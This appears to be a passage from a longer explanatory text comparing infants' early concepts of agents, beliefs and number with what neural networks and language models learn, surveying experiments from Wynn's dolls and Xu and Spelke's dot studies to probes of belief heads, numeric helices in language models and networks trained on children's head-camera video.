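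A language model can do some of the work of building the planner. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn pictures and written rules into a formal description of the scene, and gave this to an inverse planner. In one task, people watched a student walk around a campus and judged what the student believed about the food trucks there. The combined system correlated 0.80 with their judgements, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's o3. When Gemini answered from its own formal description without the planner, the correlation was only 0.03, so it could describe the scene but couldn't work out what the student believed. The system still depends on simple grids and explicit rules, and o3 did about as well on several other tasks.

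### Learning about animacy first

If infants start with animacy and use it to learn about goals, networks might benefit from learning in the same order. Treger and Ullman tested this with pictures modelled on Woodward's experiment. An actor moves to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right. Animate actors, such as a girl, follow the object to its new place, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, return to the same place as before.

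Treger and Ullman gave one network a label indicating whether the actor was animate, but no information about what the label meant. A second network received no label. With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached perfect accuracy, while the other reached about 80%. After further training to deal with unfamiliar actors, the first was again perfect and the second reached only 65%. They found a similar advantage when the label identified the actor's goal.

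These results are close to inevitable, because in this artificial world the label determines which of the two rules applies. Another of their experiments is more informative. Both networks saw two extra frames that showed whether the actor moved by itself. One network first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from these frames, then to predict their behaviour. The other learned to predict behaviour from all the frames at once. The first was nearly perfect, while the second improved from about 60% to 85% as its training data grew, so it might have caught up eventually. This is decent evidence that learning animacy first reduces the amount of training data needed, though the researchers had to choose the concept and provide the correct labels, and babies presumably get neither kind of help.

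Treger and Ullman also gave a similar task to 200 adults and eight general-purpose models that accept images and text. The table shows how often people and the newer model from each company predicted that the actor would go to the same object as before. A low rate is correct for an inanimate actor.

| | Animate actor (%) | Inanimate actor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 |
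| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 |

All four models treated animate and inanimate actors differently. But Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that even a person or a dog would return to the same place, and GPT-5.2 often predicted that a ball would follow an object. The older models' choices were mostly close to chance. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the trend suggests that they would do better.

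Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models two tests from psychology. In one, a person who can't see everything on the shelves asks for an object, and the right choice depends on what that person can see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ignored the other person's view in 78% of trials, as children tend to, but several did better with it. In the other test, which showed moving triangles, the models attributed fewer intentions to the triangles than most adults do. No model resembled typical adults on both tests.

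### Beliefs in language models

Researchers can give language models the classic false-belief test in words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. A research assistant wrote 40 new tasks for the study, so the model couldn't have memorised them. It could still have learned the general pattern of such stories, which are common in psychology textbooks.

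Tomer Ullman objects that small changes in wording make models fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that they would believe the label. The model seems to have followed a memorised story pattern.

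*Understanding Large Language Models* also reports a reply from a later study, which found that many of these errors came from misunderstanding the situation rather than failing to represent beliefs. For example, a model that doesn't infer that people can see through a transparent bag will give the wrong answer even if it keeps perfect track of who believes what. More recent models match people on many of these tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but simple wording changes can still lower their scores.

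Researchers have therefore looked for representations of beliefs inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They trained probes on the models' attention heads and could read off what was true in a story and what a character believed. Changing the corresponding activity also changed the models' answers, even on tasks not used to train the probes, so the models were apparently using this information.

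*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models, reports "belief heads" in two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, with different heads for a personal belief and a belief attributed to someone else. During one Pythia model's training, its ability to handle beliefs changed in step with the effect of switching these heads off. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which belief and reality share a slot and the model separates them by how it routes information.

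These findings make it unlikely that language models only match story patterns, but the wording objection also applies to their internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that models' representations of what is true in a story stay fairly stable when the prompt changes, but their representations of what a character believes shift even with changes that shouldn't matter. A poor grasp of transparent bags can't explain that shift. The representations were more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, so the problem may lie more with small models than with language models in general.

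## The concept of number

Babies' concepts of objects and agents seem to stay in use for life, but children build most of the adult concept of number later. Psychologists distinguish three things that people call number:

- The *approximate number system* is an imprecise sense of how many things there are. It lets a person see at a glance that one flock of birds is about twice as large as another.
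- *Exact tracking* keeps a separate mental record of each thing, up to three or four things.
- The *counting numbers* are exact and have no upper limit. Someone who has this concept knows that 58 is one more than 57, although nobody can see the difference between 57 dots and 58.

Babies and many other animals have the first two. In *Core systems of number*, Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004) argue that neither system can represent fractions, negative numbers or even exact whole numbers.

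### Telling 8 dots from 16

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, habituated 16 babies to pictures of either 8 or 16 dots, then showed them both numbers in turn. The babies looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 8 and 12 dots, another 16 babies looked about equally at both.

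Sixteen dots usually cover more of the page than eight, or sit closer together, so a baby might respond to area or density instead of number. During habituation, the total area of the dots was therefore the same on average for both groups, but the density differed. In the test pictures, the density was the same for both numbers, but the area differed. A baby who responded to density would have seen no difference between the test pictures. One who responded to area would have preferred the same picture whichever number she had seen before.

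The results fit Weber's law, which holds that whether someone can tell two amounts apart depends on their ratio, not on the difference between them. One way to model this is to give each number a place on a mental line:

*place of n = log n + random error*

If the error is typically the same size everywhere on the line, only the distance between two numbers matters, and that distance is log(*n₂/n₁*).

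| Dots | Difference | Distance on the line | Six months | Ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 8 | 0.69 | succeed | |
| 16 and 32 | 16 | 0.69 | succeed | |
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 0.41 | fail | succeed |
| 16 and 24 | 8 | 0.41 | fail | |
| 8 and 10 | 2 | 0.22 | | fail |

Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 16 from 24, although both pairs differ by eight. *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants* (Xu and Arriaga, 2007) reports the results at ten months. A number line with even spacing and an error that grows with the number would predict almost the same pattern.

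Precision improves with age. Wang and Feigenson (2020) found that four-month-olds respond to a fourfold change in number but are less precise than six-month-olds. Adults can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 9 to 10, according to *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number*. Babies have similar limits when they hear sequences of sounds, so the system isn't specific to vision.

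The evidence that infants have a sense of number could be stronger. Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, examined the spread of published *p*-values, which should cluster well below 0.05 if an effect is real. They found support for a sense of both small and large numbers, but the large-number studies were less robust and had less statistical power.

### Choosing between buckets of crackers

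*The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More* (Feigenson, Carey and Hauser, 2002) showed that Weber's law doesn't govern every judgement of quantity. Under the law, babies who can tell 2 from 3 should find it even easier to tell 2 from 4, but they didn't. An experimenter put crackers one at a time into two tall buckets, and a baby of ten or twelve months then crawled to one of them. The babies saw each cracker go in but couldn't see inside the buckets. Each baby chose only once, so none could learn from practice.

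| Choice | Babies who chose the larger number |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 26 of 32 |
| 2 or 3 | 26 of 32 |
| 3 or 4 | 13 of 28 |
| 2 or 4 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 or 6 | 6 of 16 |

The babies chose the bucket with more crackers when neither held more than three, and otherwise chose at random. The ratio can't explain this, because 2 and 4 have the same ratio as 1 and 2. When the crackers stayed in view on trays, 13 of 16 babies chose six over three, so three crackers weren't simply enough for them.

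Feigenson and colleagues infer that the babies opened a mental record, called an object file, for each cracker, and could keep about three files for each bucket. The limit can't be three in total, since a choice between 2 and 3 involves five crackers. Rhesus monkeys choosing between hidden apple slices behaved the same way, with a limit of four.

This is why many psychologists think babies have two systems. Babies can tell apart large numbers of dots, even when one set has 16, as long as the ratio is large enough. With hidden crackers, they succeed only when there are few enough, and a larger ratio doesn't help. Small numbers can also be harder than large ones. In dot experiments with strict controls for area and density, babies can tell 8 from 16 but fail to tell 2 from 4.

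The second system isn't mainly about number, though. When one bucket held a single huge cracker and the other two small ones with half its area in total, 12 of 16 babies chose the huge one. When the total areas were equal, only 6 of 16 chose two crackers over one. The babies seem to have compared the total amount of food. Feigenson (2002) also found that babies responded to total size rather than number when there were only a few objects.

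Object files can nonetheless support exact judgements of number. Fourteen-month-olds who watch one, two or three objects go into a box will search for the right number, even when the researchers control for size. If four go in, the babies take out one and stop. The files represent number only implicitly, because there is one file for each object and no symbol for "three". They also work only for things that behave like objects. Babies who can add solid objects that look like piles of sand fail when the piles are real sand.

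### Wynn's dolls

In 1992 Karen Wynn tested whether five-month-olds can add and subtract. In the addition test, a baby saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and a second doll went behind the screen from the side. When the screen dropped, the baby saw either one doll or two. In the subtraction test, the screen hid two dolls and a hand took one away. Babies looked longer at one doll after the addition and at two after the subtraction. In a further experiment, after 1 + 1, they looked at three dolls for 11.9 seconds and at two for 10.0, so they weren't just expecting more than one.

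Wynn concluded that humans are born with arithmetical abilities. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, describes this as the view that babies have mental symbols for the number of hidden objects and can add or subtract one.

Replications have had mixed results. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) pooled 12 studies covering 26 groups and 550 infants. In 22 groups, babies looked longer at the wrong answer on average. The overall effect was fairly small, at 0.34 standard deviations. But studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and five methods of checking for this produced different estimates. One lowered the effect to 0.24. Another, which uses how results vary with sample size to estimate what a very large study would find, lowered it to about zero.

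Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) defends the method that estimates an effect of zero, and argues that the analysis missed some of the bias. For example, the analysis counted Wynn's result with three dolls as non-significant because a two-sided test gives a *p*-value of 0.055, but Wynn used a one-sided test and treated the result as significant. The studies were also small, with 7 to 46 babies in each group, and the people moving the dolls knew which answer was wrong. A large replication would be more useful than another reanalysis.

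Even if the effect is real, it might not involve arithmetic, because a baby with an object file for each doll could notice that one is missing. Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated Wynn's result in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic* and found that babies reacted to the wrong number of dolls whether or not a doll had changed identity behind the screen. This is consistent with object files, which can track an object without recording what kind of object it is.

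The best evidence for object files comes from *What Representations Might Underlie Infant Numerical Knowledge?* (Uller, Carey and colleagues, 1999). Eight-month-olds succeeded at 1 + 1 if the first object was on the stage before the screen went up, but failed if the screen was there from the start. The sum is the same in both cases, but a baby who had to imagine the first object behind the screen might find it harder to keep a file for that object.

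Familiarity could also matter, since babies in the addition test see one doll, the wrong answer, just before the screen hides it. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, replicated Wynn's result using her type of analysis, but a fuller analysis showed that boys and girls behaved differently and that the boys didn't behave as Wynn would predict. Other studies gave babies more time to get used to the dolls and still found Wynn's effect.

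Sums such as 5 + 5 are too large for object files, so they are a better test of arithmetic. Koleen McCrink and Wynn reported in 2004 that babies also form expectations about these sums. But they tested only two groups of 13 babies, and the effect was 0.78 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

### How children learn to count

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but will hand over a fistful of toys if someone asks for two. They learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three". Soon after that, most of them work out how to use counting to produce any number in their list.

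Carey explains this change as follows:

1. The child learns the number words as a meaningless sequence, like a rhyme.
2. She links the first few words to sets that she can track with object files. "Two" comes to apply to any set that matches a stored pair, one to one.
3. She notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set.
4. She generalises this to the whole list, so that each word means one more than the word before it.

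According to Le Corre and Carey (2007), another early system, set-based quantification, helps with this by handling distinctions such as "a dog" versus "some dogs". The approximate number system plays no part in these steps. They report that children connect number words to approximate amounts only about six months after they learn how counting works. Children's estimates for one to four things also lack the growing error that the approximate system would produce.

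Xu and Spelke give the approximate system a larger role. They suggest that exact number depends on language, because children first connect number words to only one of the two systems and then combine the two as they learn what counting is for.

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel objects that Carey needs too many systems. Le Corre and Carey (2008) note in their reply, *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations*, that Gallistel accepts only the approximate system of the three preverbal systems they propose. If number words got their meaning from approximate amounts, children should make that connection first, so the six-month delay is a problem for this view.

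Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised a different objection in 2006. What the child knows about "one", "two" and "three" fits the rule that each number word means one more than the word before. But it also fits a system that starts again after some point, as the hours do after twelve. This is the "grue" problem again, because too many rules fit the same examples. Carey can reply that the child's list of number words doesn't repeat, but the list also stops somewhere, and nothing in it implies that numbers go on for ever.

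A third objection comes from a 2012 study of children by Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner. Many children who could count out sets correctly didn't know that when one thing is added to a set, the next number word gives the new total. Children may therefore learn counting as a procedure first and understand the rule in step 4 only later. This seems the most serious objection, because step 4 is supposed to explain how children come to count correctly.

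### Number in image networks

In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found that some units in a network trained only to name objects in photographs are tuned to number. (A unit produces one of the values in a layer's activity.) One unit might respond most to five dots, for example, and less to four or six. Some neurons in monkeys never trained with numbers behave similarly. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found such units in a network with random weights, which raised the question of whether a sense of number needs any learning.

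To test whether a unit responds to number rather than area or density, researchers use several sets of dot pictures. In one set all dots are the same size, in another the dots' total area is fixed, and in a third the dots spread over a fixed region. A unit that responds to area will respond most strongly to different numbers in different sets, while one tuned to number will respond most strongly to the same number in every set.

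Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, repeated both tests with these controls and added a harder one:

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Units tuned to number | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Sharpness of tuning | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy at choosing the picture with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy at choosing the higher proportion of white dots, when the count of white dots is misleading | 49.9% | 60.6% |

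In the last task, a picture with three white dots out of four has a higher proportion of white than one with five out of ten, although it has fewer white dots. Younger children perform at about chance on a similar task and improve with age. The untrained network also performed at chance. Training on photographs made the directions for number and proportion more nearly perpendicular in all 12 network designs that Cho and colleagues examined. This made it easier to read one without interference from the other. Training without labels had a similar effect.

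Number-tuned units and success on a simple comparison test are weak evidence for a concept of number, because a network can have both without having learned anything. In the comparison tests, a probe made the choices, so the network may carry information about number without ever using it.

Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, tested whether a network comes to follow Weber's law as it learns. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, and after each of 90 passes through its training pictures they measured how similar its representations of different numbers were, from 1 to 9. They treated more similar numbers as harder to tell apart, and looked for three effects that people show:

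- *Distance*: 2 and 9 are easier to tell apart than 5 and 6.
- *Size*: 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9, although the difference is the same.
- *Ratio*: pairs with a larger ratio are easier.

The distance and ratio effects grew with training, though they were weaker for some picture sets, including one of clip art. The size effect stayed weak. Only the size effect can show that large numbers are represented closer together or less precisely, because an evenly spaced number line with constant error would also produce a distance effect. The ratio effect is limited evidence for this, since pairs of small numbers with a large ratio usually have a large difference too.

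Wang and Varma also tested the network on 43 geometric concepts. For each one, it had to pick which of six images lacked a property such as a right angle or a hole. Its accuracy rose with training for four of seven classes of concept, including straight lines and basic shapes, but hardly at all for symmetry, mirror images and geometric transformations. People did better overall. Each concept had only one set of images, so some other difference between the images could have revealed the answer.

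*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven open models that take in pictures and answer in words could judge the number of objects in a picture. The pictures showed up to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures, and the models chose from twelve answers. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 84%, compared with about 8% for guessing. Fixing the total area or the spread of the objects did not lower accuracy, so the models probably weren't relying on either. The possible answers were mostly spaced at ratios of around 2 to 3 (such as 29, 46 and 74), so a rough sense of quantity might be enough for the larger numbers.

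Linear probes could read the number from an early stage of the models' visual processing. Fu and colleagues found that the differences in accuracy mainly reflected how well the language part turned this information into an answer. A model that counts badly may therefore still represent number fairly well.

### A robot that counts

Children often point at things as they count them. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) tested whether movement helps a network learn to count. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten balls in turn. The network learned to give the count and to predict the arm's next position.

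With a tenth of the training data, the robot's network reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for a network that only had images. This comparison exaggerates the robot's advantage, because both networks had first trained on photographs, which lowered the image-only network's accuracy. Without this earlier training, the scores were 90.1% and 75.4%. With all the data, the gap was only 2.4 points.

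The information in the movements can't explain the advantage, because the network still reached 96.6% when Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the arm positions so that they no longer matched the images. They conclude that having to predict movement usefully constrains learning. The advantage might also come from the robot's network having a memory and processing the images in order, while the image-only networks saw a single image or averaged several. The robot's network might have learned to count the steps in the sequence rather than the balls.

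It learned "one" first, then "two" and so on, as children do, while the image-only network was partly right about all the numbers from early on. This order persisted when each round of training began with the large numbers, but the greater frequency of small numbers in the training data could also explain it. The network's activity moved around a circle as it counted, and its final position on the circle indicated the total. That works for one to ten, but it is not evidence that the network has a rule for counting past ten, which step 4 of Carey's account requires.

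### Numbers inside language models

Language models mostly encounter numbers as written digits. Researchers can study how a model arranges them by giving it the sentence "The number is 1", then the same sentence with each number up to 100, and finding the direction in which its activity varies most. Fu and colleagues used this method and cite earlier evidence that language models arrange numbers on a roughly logarithmic line. On such a line, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100, as in the approximate number system.

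A logarithmic line is poorly suited to exact arithmetic because 57 and 58 are almost in the same place. In 2024 Amit Levy and Mor Geva reported that language models also represent each digit as a position on a circle. For the last digit of *n*, the position is

*( cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10) )*

so 7, 17 and 27 are all in the same place, and 9 is next to 0. Levy and Geva point out that models' wrong answers often have one wrong digit rather than being close to the right answer. A model might answer 433 instead of 333, for example, while someone estimating would be more likely to say 330.

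In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent a number *n* in a way that is close to a mixture of *n* itself, which forms a straight line, and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and the 10-number circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase that makes a full turn every ten steps.

This arrangement is useful for addition because angles can be added. On the circle that repeats every 100, each number is 3.6 degrees from the next. To add 27 and 35:

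*27 × 3.6° + 35 × 3.6° = 97.2° + 126° = 223.2° = 62 × 3.6°*

The result is the position of 62. On the circle that repeats every ten, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees. The position of 2 is at 72 degrees, so the last digit is also correct.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activity for one number in a sum with the point on the helix for another number. The model's output shifted towards the new sum. This is good evidence that the models use the helix to add, though they did not work out exactly how the later layers combine the two angles. Levy and Geva's interventions on the digit circles also support a causal role for those circles.

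Neither infant system contains anything like these circles. Seven and 17 have something in common mainly because people write numbers in base ten, which babies know nothing about. The circles are closer to what children learn later from number words with a repeating pattern. The logarithmic line looks more like the approximate number system, but in a model trained only on text, the line arranges numerals and may have no connection to how many things are in a picture. Neither the circles nor the line resembles object files, which stand for particular things.

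Current models' skill at mathematics does not show whether they have the infant's number sense. Wang and Varma note that a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and models have since gone further. A model can use exact codes to calculate and write proofs without any sense of quantity, but it could also have an approximate sense. Researchers could test for one by giving a model pictures and sounds with area, density and duration controlled, and checking whether its errors depend on the ratio between the numbers being compared. They could then alter its internal representation of an amount and see whether its estimates, comparisons and sums all change to match.

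## Innate and learned knowledge, and networks trained on children's experience

Some units in an untrained network with random weights respond to particular numbers of items, although nobody designed them to. Babies' early concepts could also come from something other than experience, as Spelke believes. But if babies learn these concepts from what they see, a network trained on similar images might learn them too.

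### Content, machinery and maturation

Suppose a four-month-old expects a hidden ball to stay where it is. She may have been born representing objects as things that last, which would be innate content. Or she may have started with innate learning machinery, such as a tendency to predict what she will see next and adjust when she is wrong, and learned from four months of watching that things last. A third possibility is maturation, in which her representation of objects develops on a biological timetable, as teeth do, and appears after birth without being learned.

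The age at which an ability appears is a poor guide to whether it is innate, because an unlearned ability may take four months to mature and one that appears at two months may already be learned. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) therefore defines innateness by experience. She counts a system as innate if it already works when a baby first gets usable information about the things it deals with, and as learned if such encounters shape it.

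In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2024) think the important question is what learning starts from. They call this the acquisition base, and it includes everything in the mind that isn't learned. Empiricists think it consists mostly of the senses, control of movement and general-purpose learning. Nativists think it also includes abstract representations, or learning mechanisms that work only for particular domains.

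### The case for core knowledge

Researchers have raised animals in the dark to test whether they need visual experience to perceive depth, which can't be done with babies. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson built a "visual cliff", a platform with glass on both sides. One side looked like a small step down and the other like a long drop, but the glass made both equally safe. Rats raised in the dark avoided the apparent drop the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the drop over a few days as their vision improved. The cats can't have learned this from falling, since the glass had always held them. Spelke concludes that depth perception is innate, and applies similar reasoning to objects, places and number.

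Chicks are especially useful because they can see and walk well soon after hatching, and researchers can control everything they see before a test. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that newly hatched chicks recognise partly hidden objects. In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborn babies can also see a half-hidden rod as a single thing if it moves in rapid jumps. Earlier results with smoothly moving rods had suggested that babies needed about four months to do this, which made it seem that chicks are born with the ability and babies learn it. In a commentary on Spelke's book, Vallortigara suggests that babies have the mechanism from birth, but that their perception of ordinary motion takes months to mature.

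Shared limitations are also evidence for a shared system. Researchers showed rats where food was in a rectangular room, disoriented them and let them search for it. The rats used the distances and directions of the walls, but ignored an obvious landmark such as a single white wall. To Spelke's surprise, 18-month-old children did the same when looking for a hidden toy, although they used landmarks when they weren't disoriented. It's hard to see why a toddler who had learned to find her way by trial and error would ignore a brightly coloured wall.

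Studies of newborn humans also provide some direct evidence. Newborns look longer at a picture when the number of things in it matches the number of syllables they are hearing, if the choice is between 4 and 12 but not between 4 and 8. They have had very little chance to learn that pictures and sounds can match in number.

Vallortigara describes another kind of innate knowledge. Chicks that have never seen an animal prefer things that move like animals, change speed or have a face-like pattern. The preference is so general that a cat's movement attracts them as much as a hen's. It usually leads a chick to its mother, whose appearance it then learns. This knowledge falls somewhere between content and machinery, because the chick starts with a rough idea of what to learn from and has to learn the rest.

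### Objections to innate knowledge

In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, a response to Spelke's book, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that she treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and doesn't explain how it develops in each individual. They count any functional change that results from experience as learning, and think researchers should treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. Spelke replies that no experiment could meet this standard, because a heartbeat is a form of stimulation and an animal can't live without one. She also points out that a concussion changes how someone thinks, but nobody would call that learning.

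Spelke's reply to their standard of evidence is convincing, but they are right that the explanation has a gap. Before birth, a mouse's eyes produce waves of activity that resemble the patterns it will see when it moves around. Spelke guesses that similar activity could simulate solid, moving objects and prepare the brain for real ones. If so, the line between innate and learned knowledge would be less clear than it seems. The brain would be learning from examples it had made itself, much as a network can train on artificial video, but the result would be innate by her definition because no real object had shaped it.

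Other commentators question the evidence. Vincent Reid suggests that babies may learn something before birth from light that enters the womb. Spelke answers that rats and chicks kept in darkness during this period see at least as well as newborn humans. Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler think she reads too much into how long babies look. She replies that studies of reaching support all the findings she cites about objects, and that studies in which animals walk or run to what they want support many of her other conclusions.

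Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu challenge the idea that core knowledge is fixed. They showed adults and preschoolers a few events that broke a core principle, such as a ball passing through a wall. Both groups then became more likely to predict further violations. Participants were more willing to change their minds about agents than about objects, and often tried to explain away what the ball did, for instance by supposing the wall had a gap. This is evidence that people can override core principles when they make explicit predictions. It doesn't show that they learned those principles, and Liu and Xu accept that the automatic system might be unchanged.

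Margolis and Laurence object that Spelke's six systems are too few, and that children's experience is too poor to explain everything else children come to know. Researchers can use networks to test claims like this one.

### The argument from networks

In outline, the argument against innate content is:

1. A network starts without a certain concept.
2. It trains on data like those an infant receives.
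3. It acquires the same concept that infants have.
4. So infants could learn the concept from their experience, and innate content isn't needed to explain it.

This is a good reply to anyone who says a baby's experience contains too little information. But we can conclude that babies actually learn the concept only if we also assume that they learn whatever can be learned from their experience.

Language models are poor evidence for premise 2. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimates in *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) that they train on ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more language than a child hears. Researchers have therefore turned to video from cameras worn on children's heads. The SAYCam collection has 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week. Another collection, BabyView,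 has 868 hours from 34 children aged about five months to five years in the version used in recent studies.

In a well-known early study of word learning, published in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network from scratch on video from one SAYCam child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances that adults had spoken to the child. The network learned to give similar numbers to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different numbers to those that didn't. To test a word such as "apple", the researchers gave the network four pictures and counted the best match as its choice. On frames from the child's video, it did about as well as CLIP, which was trained on a vast number of internet pictures and captions. It did much worse on pictures of single objects against a white background.

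The result makes it less plausible that children need special built-in rules to start connecting words with things. But it leaves much of Quine's problem unsolved, because a network that connected "rabbit" with long ears would also pick the rabbit out of four pictures.

In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) searched the same network for things the child had seen but that nobody had named. They used CLIP to label each unit with the word that best fitted the pictures it responded to. One unit was labelled "rug", a word outside the network's vocabulary, and they could use units like this to pick out the right picture. The unheard words tended to be ones that children learn later. This fits the idea that visual categories can come before names, but the method makes such categories easy to find. Slightly under half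 of the 200 object classes appeared among the network's labels, but so did about 28% when the network had random weights. Ke and colleagues also chose the units partly by their responses to the same collection of pictures that they used in the test.

### The Zero-shot World Model

The strongest result for the learnability argument so far comes from Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. "Zero-shot" means that the network does a task without having trained on examples of it. Its training is simple:

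1. Take two frames of a video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart.
2. Give the network the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second, in small square patches.
3. Let it predict the rest of the second frame, and adjust its weights to reduce the error in the pixels.

The 10% is too little to tell the network what things look like, so it has to get their appearance from the first frame. The patches mainly provide information about how things, or the camera, have moved. After training, researchers can therefore move a patch and find out what the network predicts will move with it. To find the edges of a cup, they make a small patch of the cup appear slightly to the right in the second frame. They compare the prediction with the one they get without this change, and count everything that moved along with the patch as part of the cup. In general,

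*answer = summary of the difference between prediction(original frames) and prediction(edited frames)*

The researchers also follow a point from one frame to the next by marking it and looking for the mark in the prediction. To judge depth, they apply the same method to pictures from two viewpoints, since near things shift more than distant ones.

The table shows how the network performed after training on BabyView. The last column shows how much of the training the network needed to reach 80% of its eventual improvement.

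| Task | Result | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two points is further away | Over 90% correct, better than GPT-4o | 4.6% |
| What happens when a hand moves an object | Near 100% for almost all types of event | 8.7% |
| How points move between frames | Close to networks trained on labelled motion | 17.4% |
| Where an object begins and ends | Similar to some networks trained on labelled objects, but below the best | 69.8% |

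Aw and colleagues also trained the network on only 132 hours of video, about two weeks of waking life, from a single child aged 9 to 30 months. The network did about as well on most tasks. Showing it the video only once, roughly in the order the child had lived it, made little difference. They advise caution about the order in which the abilities emerged, because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring.

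The physics test is fairly easy. Its scenes show a hand and one or two objects, and the network has to predict, for example, whether an object moves when something pushes it or falls with its support. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame, so the network mostly has to predict which things move and roughly in what direction. The test doesn't cover object permanence. The network handles only two frames, less than half a second apart, so it has no way to keep track of a ball hidden behind a screen.

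The methods for asking questions are also built in. When Aw and colleagues replaced them with a simpler method that looks for similar features in the two frames, the network did worse on the three tasks where they tried this. The researchers suggest that evolution could have given babies brain circuits that play the same role as the built-in methods, with the knowledge itself coming from experience. They call this a form of "architectural nativism".

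The network learns from video which surfaces move together, but the researchers supplied the rule that such surfaces make up one object. That rule is close to Spelke's account of how babies divide a scene into objects. This makes it harder to say that nothing about objects is innate, since a nativist could reasonably reply that part of the concept was there from the start.

### When similar data don't work

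In December 2025 another team reported a less encouraging result. In Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, the researchers trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it with the possible and impossible videos of IntPhys 2. They compared it with three other networks:

| Network | Training video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
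| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixed collection, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |

Guessing would give 50%. Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough, and that information about a child's own actions could help. But the experiment can't show that children's video is poor training data, because every network scored close to chance, including one trained on thousands of times more data. The test may have been too hard for all of them.

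Aw and colleagues' work suggests that the learning method matters a lot. On their easier physics test, V-JEPA 2 did nearly perfectly after its usual training but not after training on BabyView, while their own network did well after training on the same children's video. Performance dropped substantially when they hid equal amounts of both frames instead of showing the first one whole. So one network's failure on SAYCam is weak evidence that babies need innate content, because a different learner might have succeeded.

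### Whether the data are like an infant's

Head-camera video is much closer to a baby's experience than films from the internet, but the recordings begin after some abilities have already appeared. SAYCam starts at six months, and the single child in BabyView was already nine months old. Babies pass the rotating-screen test at three and a half to five and a half months, and their brains group pictures into categories at two months. Training a network on a nine-month-old's video therefore can't show that the same knowledge was available to a three-month-old.

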